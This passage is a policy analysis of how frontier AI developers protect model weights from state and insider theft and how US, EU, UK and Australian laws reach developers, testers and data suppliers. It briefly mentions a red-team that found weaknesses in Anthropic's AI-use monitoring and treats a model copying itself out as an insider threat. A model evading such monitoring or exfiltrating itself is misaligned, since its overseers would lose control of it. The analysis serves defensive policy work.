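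Zvi (2026), who comments on the whole document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it mildly reassuring. He expected mistakes at least this bad but did not expect Anthropic to disclose them all, though he adds that this assumes the company did not leave out the worst. His view seems right, because a company that publishes embarrassing failures deserves more trust than one that publishes none, and publishing none does not show that a company is safer. Anthropic also let an outsider, a METR employee, spend three weeks early in 2026 attacking its system for monitoring AI use. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

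Outside reviewers and the company each see what the other misses, so their agreement about sophisticated state attackers is some evidence. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which has published nothing as detailed about the limits of the security of its model weights.

### What other developers have promised

Almost every large developer has now published a policy that mentions the theft of model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 of the policies it compared cover weight security, while only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities. The security measures that the policies would require vary widely.

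Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is the easiest to compare because it uses RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. By that standard, a company at SL3 is adequately protected until its models can automate AI research. The framework recommends these levels for the whole industry, and says one company's security does much less good if its rivals are careless.

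OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, bases its security requirements on two thresholds of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs strong security controls. OpenAI had not yet defined the controls needed for a model that reaches "Critical", and promised to halt further development until it had. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The framework doesn't specify a RAND level or which attackers the "High" controls should stop.

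In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition is a considerable loophole, because the best defences against a state are also the ones that make work slowest and least convenient. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought that Meta's framework was fairly comprehensive but that its threshold for action was too high.

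xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed in its 2025 framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker who was not a state. That is roughly SL3, and the wording makes clear that the claim does not cover state attackers. The Future of Life Institute criticised the framework for not specifying what happens when a model crosses one of its thresholds.

Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, signed an international pledge at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to invest in cyber security and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. The pledge doesn't specify a level of security or which attackers the defences should stop. The Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. Like several Chinese companies, Z.ai publishes the weights of many of its models, and those weights no longer need protection from theft. Its training methods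 and unreleased models still do, and they presumably interest American intelligence agencies.

These documents are useful mainly because a later reviewer can hold the company to them. A named security level, such as Google DeepMind's, is more useful for this than a long statement of good intentions. None of the documents is evidence of how secure a company is.

### What the companies have done

Former OpenAI employees had warned about the company's security well before the 2026 reviews. Besides Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, William Saunders, a former researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. If he was right, OpenAI was well short of SL3 at the time. Saunders had left after disagreements with the company,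 but he was in a good position to know what access he had had.

OpenAI has since tightened its security. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had moved some of its technology onto machines isolated from other networks, put fingerprint readers on certain rooms and vetted staff more strictly. Its systems could no longer connect to the internet without approval. The company had also begun dividing projects into "tents", and people working on one model had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing it in a shared office. One person told the paper that, at first, staff had access to either everything or nothing.

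Both companies have since hired people who used to do this work for the government. Constantin reported in November 2026, again following the Financial Times, that AI developers were hiring from American intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI's recruits reportedly included people from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed threats, said that spies now targeted big technology companies "in the same way" as they targeted countries. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the hires suggest that the developers agree.

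These are sensible steps, and several are on RAND's lists for SL3 and SL4, but they leave plenty of room for error. OpenAI already had its fingerprint readers and tents when an outside team reached its internal code through a help forum in July 2026, and when an engineer allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room that September. Neither incident needed a state's resources. An expensive SL4 programme would still leave a company easy to break into if gaps like these remained, which is why RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next.

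### Why the gap persists

The companies do not lack money, and ignorance cannot explain the gap in their defences. They have known about RAND's scale since 2024, and OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed to the SL5 draft.

Part of the gap comes from incentives. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that better security at $300 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 3%. The developer would save an expected $140 million a year (seven percentage points of $2 billion), so it would lose money on the improvement. Society as a whole would save $840 million. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that no single company can justify commercially.

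Companies probably resist stronger security more because it would slow them down than because of the expense. Faisal and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) both reported the Financial Times's findings, and ynet added that stronger security could cost the companies a lot. The SL4 and SL5 measures that were most controversial among RAND's experts were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. A developer that spends three months moving its researchers into sealed rooms can see how much work it lost but can't tell whether it prevented a theft.

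Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company could not secure its model weights without cutting the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impossible or unjustified. Restricted software would make a cut less disruptive, since researchers can run experiments through it without being able to copy the model. But someone has to build and maintain that software, and researchers will keep needing features it doesn't yet have.

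RAND's experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic's use of such limits suggests that a company can have them and still serve customers. Whether the limits are tight enough to stop an attacker is unclear, and may be the subject of one of the six redacted caveats.

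A company can't buy everything it needs to defend itself. An intelligence agency may know which developer a foreign service is trying to enter, and how, but it can't normally tell people who lack a security clearance. A recruit from the CIA brings experience of how spies work but has no right to see current intelligence reports. Gekker and colleagues list government sharing of classified threat intelligence among the needs of AI developers. Of all the priorities their experts considered, they ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, which no company can supply, as the most important, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second.

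Vetting has the same limit. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff sensitivity, with interviews of the candidate and of people who know them at the top two. They call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough. Even with these interviews, a company can't look up whether a candidate's cousin works for a foreign defence ministry.

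### Whether SL5 is worth attempting

Some specialists think it is a mistake to aim for SL5, the highest security level. Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could seriously hinder a billion-dollar state operation. If they are right, a company that spends years on SL5 gains a false sense of safety. The weights have to be decrypted somewhere to be used, people have to maintain the machines, and a state can keep trying until one of those people makes a mistake.

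Security measures could also defeat their purpose by slowing research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival and its security measures slow its research by a quarter. If the rival keeps up its old pace, the lead shrinks by three months a year and is gone in two years, even if nothing is stolen. A theft would close the gap faster, but it might never happen, so a developer might reasonably prefer faster research to tighter security.

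Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, gives a partial reply in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, to protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and give the United States the option of SL5 if it needs it. The SL5 Task Force similarly argues that nobody has to slow down yet, but that work on the buildings and chips has to start now, or the option won't exist when a government or company wants it.

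The reply is good as far as preparation goes. It also answers part of the objection about speed, because the task force does not expect SL5 to cover every product. Its main example is a developer close to automating its own research. That developer would earn more from using such a model for internal research than from serving customers with it, so cutting the model off from the internet would cost much less than cutting off a public chatbot. The same isolation would help contain a model that tried to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as a kind of insider threat.

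It is less convincing on timing. Six months is a long time to wait for protection when a model can be out of date sooner, and a state already inside the network could use that time to finish its work. Some experts also doubt that SL5 would withstand such an attack, and having the option to build it does not resolve that doubt.

The argument for SL4 is much easier to make. States run routine operations far more often than top-priority ones, so a developer is far more likely to face the kind of attack that SL4 should stop. If routine methods failed, a state would have to decide whether to use one of its few billion-dollar efforts on this company ahead of all the ministries and weapons programmes it also wants to target. Many of the measures are already feasible, and even the doubters among RAND's experts did not claim that such defences would be useless against an ordinary intelligence operation.

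## Which critical infrastructure rules already reach AI companies

No law in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires a developer to reach SL4 or any other RAND security level. Some laws make developers publish their security practices, report break-ins or plan for certain kinds of attacker. But legislators wrote many of these laws with power companies, hospitals and cloud services in mind, and several were not yet in force in early December 2026.

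### Direct rules and contracts

A security rule can reach an AI company directly, either because a law regulates its type of business or because an official designates it by name. A regulator can then demand information from the company and usually fine it. A rule can also reach the company through its customers, in which case the regulator deals only with the customer. For example, a bank that must by law control the risks from its suppliers will write security terms into its contract with a developer, and the developer may have to put similar terms into contracts with its own suppliers.

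European financial law reaches technology suppliers both through their customers' contracts and through direct supervision. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, such as help after an incident and, for important services, a right to inspect the supplier. European regulators can also designate a supplier as critical and supervise it themselves. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business is training AI models.

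Contracts can bind a firm of any size, but their terms depend on the customer's bargaining power. A hospital that pays $100,000 a year to a developer with $500 million in annual revenue provides 0.02% of that revenue, so it will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Contracts also protect what the customer cares about. The hospital wants the developer to keep patient records private and the service running, but it has little reason to pay for better protection of model weights, because a stolen copy of the model does it no direct harm. Contracts are therefore much better suited to preventing disruption and leaks of customer data than to preventing model theft.

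The US government is probably the customer with the most bargaining power. Defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must already meet a NIST security standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and pass these terms on to subcontractors that handle the same information. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported in October that similar rules for federal contractors in general were nearly finished. These rules protect only the government's information, so a developer could comply fully and still keep its weights on a less secure network that held no government data.

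### The American sectors

In August 2026, AI was not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign to add it. An AI company can still belong to an existing sector. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2024), the information technology sector broadly includes anyone who provides hardware, software or related services, including testing and security. That description fits AI developers easily and AI testers fairly well. In testimony to a House committee in April, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) treated data centres as part of the communications and information technology sectors.

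Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector imposes few duties by itself. It mainly gives a company a federal agency to talk to and access to CISA's voluntary services, which are useful but don't require the company to secure its model weights.

The government also keeps shorter lists of the most important infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service reports that a classified list of vital assets had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top grade. CISA and other users told government auditors that the list was of little use. CISA has since begun a list of "Systemically Important Entities", which it describes in guidance on the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. This list covers organisations whose failure could cause damage that spreads across the country, and it helps the government decide whom to help first. An AI developer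 might qualify if enough banks and hospitals relied on its models. The risk of its models being stolen would be weaker grounds for inclusion, because the test concerns "disruption or malfunction".

### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report anything under it until CISA finishes the rule that puts it into effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), a lapse in government funding then forced it to postpone public meetings planned for the spring. It held them in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA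 Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

According to CISA's (2024) guide to the 2024 proposal, a company in any of the 16 sectors would have to report if it was too big to count as a small business. A company of any size would also have to report if it met one of 16 special criteria, which include providing information technology to the federal government and having to report incidents under the defence contract terms.

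The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* gives size limits ranging from 100 to 1,500 employees for some industries and from $2.5 million to $47 million in annual revenue for others. A frontier developer would exceed even the highest revenue limit many times over. A tester with fifty staff and $15 million in annual revenue would probably be exempt, but it could lose the exemption by signing a contract to test models for a federal agency.

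Companies that qualify would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Under the proposal, a serious incident includes a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, even if every service keeps running. The theft of a frontier model's weights would surely count. It is less clear whether the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, where a hacker copied details from an internal forum, would have counted. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the loss was substantial, even if it concluded that the hacker was a private individual.

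CIRCIA has two large gaps as a defence against spies. It sets no security standard, so a company with poor defences complies if it reports its break-ins promptly. The 72-hour reporting period also begins only when the company realises something has happened. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay.

If a company failed to report an incident, CISA could ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the case to the Department of Justice, but it could not impose fines itself.

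The final rule may be narrower than the proposal. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the text under review is not public, and that companies' objections to the proposal included the number of firms it would cover. Any company can meanwhile report incidents voluntarily, and Mascellino notes that CISA can protect the submitted information from public disclosure. That might appeal to a company that tests AI and wants help but fears embarrassment.

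### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals directly with frontier models but creates no duty for the companies that build them. It tells the NSA's director to use classified tests to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It also tells agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline for this framework as 1 August.

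Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

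Under the order, the access that developers give the government to covered models must be subject to suitable requirements on confidentiality, cyber security and insider risk. These requirements mostly protect a model while officials have it. The order sets no security requirements for the developer's own servers, although its aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

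The order also treats frontier models as tools for defending critical infrastructure, rather than as part of the infrastructure to be defended. It tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse for government, AI companies and infrastructure operators to cooperate on finding and fixing software flaws.

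Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order builds significant institutions even though it is voluntary. That seems right, because a later government that wanted compulsory rules would already have a definition and a testing process to use. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order, but it may hesitate to refuse officials who can act against it in other ways. In the same month, the Department of Commerce used its export powers to require licences for two of Anthropic's models.

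### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is more specific about model weights than any federal rule. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach that total. Companies above this threshold that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

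A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The wording covers theft, sabotage and insiders, but the law does not set a minimum level of protection or specify which attackers it should stop. A company could therefore comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. It can also redact details if publishing them would weaken its security.

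The law does give these documents some force, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy that a company can quietly drop, but the maximum fine is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

SB 53 is much weaker on reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights and used them for espionage might never trigger this part of the definition. The legislature chose this wording because it was mainly concerned with catastrophes, but as a result the state may not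 learn of a theft until someone uses the model to hurt people.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

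Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could matter more than a higher fine, because an auditor with access could check what the December security reviewers reportedly could not. Their value will depend on how much the auditor may inspect and publish.

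Federal legislation could weaken all three laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress, released around the time of the June order, that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The European Union's directives

The EU's main cyber security directive, NIS2, requires organisations to defend their systems and report incidents. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but many were late. It generally applies to organisations in listed sectors that have at least 50 employees, or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets.

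NIS2 lists cloud computing services but not AI developers. It defines cloud computing services as on-demand access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and a model that customers use over the internet seems to fit that definition. A developer could argue that it sells answers, not computing resources, and national regulators might disagree about this. The large cloud companies that host models are covered either way.

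A cloud provider must manage risks to its systems, train staff, control access and plan for incidents. It must also consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, and it passes the directive's duties on to suppliers through contracts. After a significant incident, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. National authorities enforce these duties. For the most important organisations, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

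Under detailed rules from 2024, significant incidents at cloud providers and data centres include any that have led, or could lead, to the loss of trade secrets. Unlike California's definition, this would clearly cover a spy copying weights or training methods without disrupting any service. Whether a developer has to report such a theft to a European authority may therefore depend on whether selling access to a model counts as cloud computing.

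The EU also has a directive on critical entities, which covers threats such as natural disasters, terrorism and sabotage. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the organisations in 11 sectors whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. These organisations normally have to assess their risks, strengthen their buildings and report disruptions, and they may request background checks on people in sensitive jobs.

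One of the 11 sectors is digital infrastructure, including data centres and cloud services. But the directive exempts that sector from most of its duties because NIS2 already covers it. NIS2 also deals with buildings and staff, though in more general terms. The exemption prevents two regulators from asking for the same documents. It also means that most of the European law written specifically for sabotage and intruders on the premises does not apply to data centres. RAND's experts thought the use of such methods against data centres set states apart from criminals.

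### The AI Act and the attackers in its code

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to secure a frontier model. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the provider's revenue. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office enforces it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

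"Adequate" is vague, so most developers look to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but has to show its compliance another way.

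Under the Code, each signatory should write down a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors", and must take into account the current and probable future capabilities of the company's models. An earlier draft set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final version does not specify a level.

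The list therefore does not name foreign states, but it is difficult to see how a frontier developer could leave them out. Anthropic warns in its securities filing that state-backed actors might pressure its employees, and OpenAI has reported that a suspected China-based group targeted its staff. A company that tells investors about such attackers can hardly tell the AI Office that it does not expect them. The best objection is that a goal nobody can meet is useless, and Anthropic says no developer can currently keep out the most sophisticated states. But the Code lets companies introduce defences in stages as their models become more capable, so a developer could adopt a goal that covers routine state operations without claiming to have met it already.

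Insiders may be a more awkward case, because Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, while the Code makes no exception for those who are hardest to stop. Anthropic might argue that its controls reduce the danger from such people even though the controls can't reliably stop them from stealing. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that was adequate.

The Code also lists practical measures, including limits on who can access the weights, encryption, checks on staff with access, and outside security reviews. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same purpose. After a serious breach, such as the removal of model weights, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days. CIRCIA's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but the Code's requirement already applies and does not depend on anyone being killed or injured.

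The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because there is little point in guarding a model that is worse than a free alternative. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a closed model could qualify for the exemption fairly soon after its release.

The other, more serious limit is that the Act's rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal work may fall outside them, provided the work isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer's most valuable model may be one it uses only for its own research. California's law doesn't have this gap, because it applies from the start of training and specifically covers unreleased weights.

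### Britain's data centres and critical suppliers

Britain's 2024 designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure added no legal duties for their operators. The duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls it the most significant reform of British cyber security law in nearly a decade.

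The bill was not yet law in early December. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December. Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK’s critical suppliers* forecast that it would become law in early 2027, with compliance deadlines probably in 2028. It might pass a little sooner, but as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* points out, many of its reforms need further regulations before they take effect.

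As introduced, the bill would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Any site that trains frontier models would be far above either threshold. The duties would apply to the data centre's operator, so a developer that rented computing power there would benefit from better locks and more reliable electricity but would not itself be regulated. An intruder who used a stolen password to reach the developer's model weights might not affect the operator's systems.

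Proposed changes to British law would require data centres, digital services such as cloud computing, and managed service providers (firms that run other companies' IT) to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter adds that they would also have to tell affected customers, and that the reporting duty would extend to some security breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. Including those breaches would bring the law closer to covering theft that causes no disruption. AI developers that count as cloud services already have some duties under 2018 regulations, which the Information Commissioner enforces.

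The bill's power to designate critical suppliers could reach an AI company by name. A regulator could use it if four conditions were met:

- the company supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation, such as a hospital trust, an electricity company or a cloud provider
- it relies on computer systems to do so
- an incident in those systems could disrupt the customer's service
- the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life in Britain

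Suppose a hospital trust uses a developer's model to read scans and could not treat emergency patients properly without it. If the trust buys the model directly, the developer could meet all four conditions. If the trust instead buys another company's scanning software that runs on the model, it depends on the model just as much, but the developer no longer supplies it directly. The regulator could then designate the software company, which would have to control the risk through its contract with the developer.

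The British power over critical suppliers is more flexible than a revenue threshold because a supplier does not have to be large to qualify. But like the American lists, it depends on the potential for disruption. It would not cover a developer that no essential service relied on, even if the developer's model was an attractive target for spies.

Late amendments to the bill address AI in other ways. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, which could include an AI company they considered a danger. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) reports another amendment, from 19 October, which would help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Later regulations would set out the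 details. In November, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that a House of Lords committee still thought the bill fell short. The committee wanted ministers to widen the scope of regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it.

### Australia's test of whose data a company holds

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act of 2018 regulates companies that commercially store or process data for governments, and those that handle "business critical data" for the operators of critical infrastructure. Such data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and details of how an essential system works. The Act might cover an AI developer whose service processed an electricity company's maintenance records, although it doesn't mention AI models and a court could interpret data processing more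 narrowly.

The operator of the infrastructure must take reasonable steps to tell a supplier when the supplier is handling this kind of data. This solves a practical problem with most supply-chain rules, since a developer with millions of customers may not know which of them are power companies. A regulated supplier must report an incident with a significant effect on its service within 12 hours, and other relevant incidents within 72 hours. The government's signals intelligence agency may act on the company's systems only as a last resort.

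The minister can also declare an asset critical in private if public knowledge of its importance would create a security risk. A government might well want to do this for a developer or tester that held something valuable, because a public designation would alert foreign intelligence services to it. But the asset must relate to one of the Act's existing sectors. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the minister used the power sensibly.

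### Three companies compared

This section uses three hypothetical American companies as examples. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue, trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations and rents the computing power it uses. It sells access to the model in every country discussed here, including to hospitals and government agencies. The tester has 50 employees and an income of $15 million, and the training-data supplier has 200 employees and $100 million in revenue. Both work only for developers.

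| Law or order | Developer | Tester | Training-data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Yes | Probably exempt as a small business | Depends on its industry's size limit |
| US: order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No | No |
| California: SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois: SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
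| EU: NIS2 | Probably, as a cloud service | Only if it counts as a security service provider active in the EU | No |
| EU: critical entities directive | Unlikely | No | No |
| EU: AI Act | Yes | No | No |
| UK: data centres, under the bill | No, but its landlord may be | No | No |
| UK: critical suppliers, under the bill | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Australia: 2018 Act | Possible | No | No |

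The developer has five definite entries, but only California's law and the AI Act already bind it. The tester and the supplier have none.

Size explains only part of this. CIRCIA's small-business limits would probably exempt the tester, but whether the supplier counts as small depends on which industry regulators place it in. Its $100 million in revenue exceeds even the highest revenue limit, $47 million, but it would count as small in an industry with a limit of 1,500 employees. Under NIS2, a tester with 50 employees just meets the size threshold, while one with 49 and a modest income does not.

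Revenue thresholds can also miss developers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above California's computing threshold, it would have to report critical incidents but not publish a security framework. The revenue threshold reasonably spares small companies the expense of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of what a thief could take from them.

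The definitions in these rules exclude testers and suppliers more completely than developers. The state laws and the AI Act regulate whoever trains a model or puts it on the market. If a developer gave a tester a copy of its model's weights, these laws would directly require only the developer to protect them. NIS2 could cover a tester that sold security testing to companies in Europe, because it regulates businesses that help others manage cyber risks. A non-profit that studied whether models deceive their users would be unlikely to fit that description.

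The laws on essential services exclude both firms for a different reason. A theft from the tester could be serious, but if the tester closed for a month, hospitals would keep their computers and banks would keep making payments. Developers might postpone a release. The tester would therefore not meet the British conditions for a critical supplier, even if the developer counted as a regulated cloud service and the tester supplied it directly.

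None of these laws would clearly have required METR to report either of its 2026 incidents, which the public knows about because METR chose to publish them. Privacy laws did require Mercor to notify people whose personal information it had lost, but those laws do not require a company to disclose whether a thief also learned how OpenAI or Meta trains its models.

The developer's own duties may fill part of the gap. The AI Act requires it to protect the model, and that duty presumably continues when it hands the weights to somebody else. A cautious developer would therefore write security terms into the tester's contract, or keep the weights on its own systems and let the tester work there. The duty doesn't clearly cover the training-data supplier's instructions for grading a model's answers, because they are not part of the model. The developer may have only commercial reasons to protect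 them.

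## Proposals to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure

Several American proposals would fill some of these gaps by making AI its own critical infrastructure sector or by putting new duties on developers. None appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

### Two versions of a 17th sector

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the broadest proposal. Under it, the president would create an AI sector by national security memorandum. The sector would cover models and their software, the data centres that run them, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would include model weights and "evaluation and alignment systems", whether they come from frontier developers or other research organisations.

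That wording seems to cover testers such as METR, which most existing laws miss. But the definition also requires an organisation's primary purpose to be developing, training, deploying and operating AI systems, and METR's purpose is to test systems built by others. The definition doesn't mention companies that produce training data either, although the paper lists poisoned training data among the main threats. Better drafting could fix both problems.

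The new sector would have a lead agency, a place in the national risk plan and its own list of systemically important companies. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI and share what they legally could with industry. The paper doesn't name the lead agency, but one of its authors, Jessica Maksimov, told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because it already manages eight sectors. The paper also recommends that Congress have CISA audit the security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with the companies.

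*Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project think tank, proposes a 17th critical infrastructure sector made up only of AI data centres. The sector would cover sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply for AI, a threshold taken from a 2025 executive order on building permits. The report focuses mainly on keeping the computers running, so its plan would do more against sabotage and power cuts than against a spy who copies model weights through an employee's account. The plan would not cover companies that test AI.

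There is good evidence that states will attack data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media discussed the reasons for it, so the attack is much easier to attribute than those on developers. However, Iran hit a cloud company's buildings outside the United States during a war. An American sector designation would not have stopped the drones, and no legal framework defines what protection the United States owes such sites.

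CISA, which would probably lead an AI sector, doesn't want one. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He gave data centres as an example but described AI itself as something derived from critical infrastructure. He also wanted to focus less on whole sectors and more on the "crown jewels", the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage.

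In 2024 the White House declined to create new critical infrastructure sectors for space and the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of many other sectors, and they thought the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no existing regulator is equal to AI's risks, and that the theft of model weights has no parallel elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the bioeconomy, but it doesn't address the one about space, since AI is also part of many other sectors.

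Protecting AI companies may not require a new critical infrastructure sector. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) describes a September bill that would have CISA strengthen the defences of biotechnology companies without designating them as critical infrastructure, and Congress could do the same for AI companies.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Warner's bill of 10 June, the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, would leave the 16 critical infrastructure sectors as they are. CISA would have to update each sector's security plan within nine months, and every two years after that. Some of the plans are more than a decade old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). CISA would also have to assess each sector's exposure to threats such as AI-assisted attacks and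 weaknesses in AI supply chains. The bill would mostly help the hospitals and power companies that use AI, though a new plan for the information technology sector could also cover developers.

Warner's July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It defines frontier models by what they can do, or could do after modification, not by the size of the company. A developer that broke the rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access, after which it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

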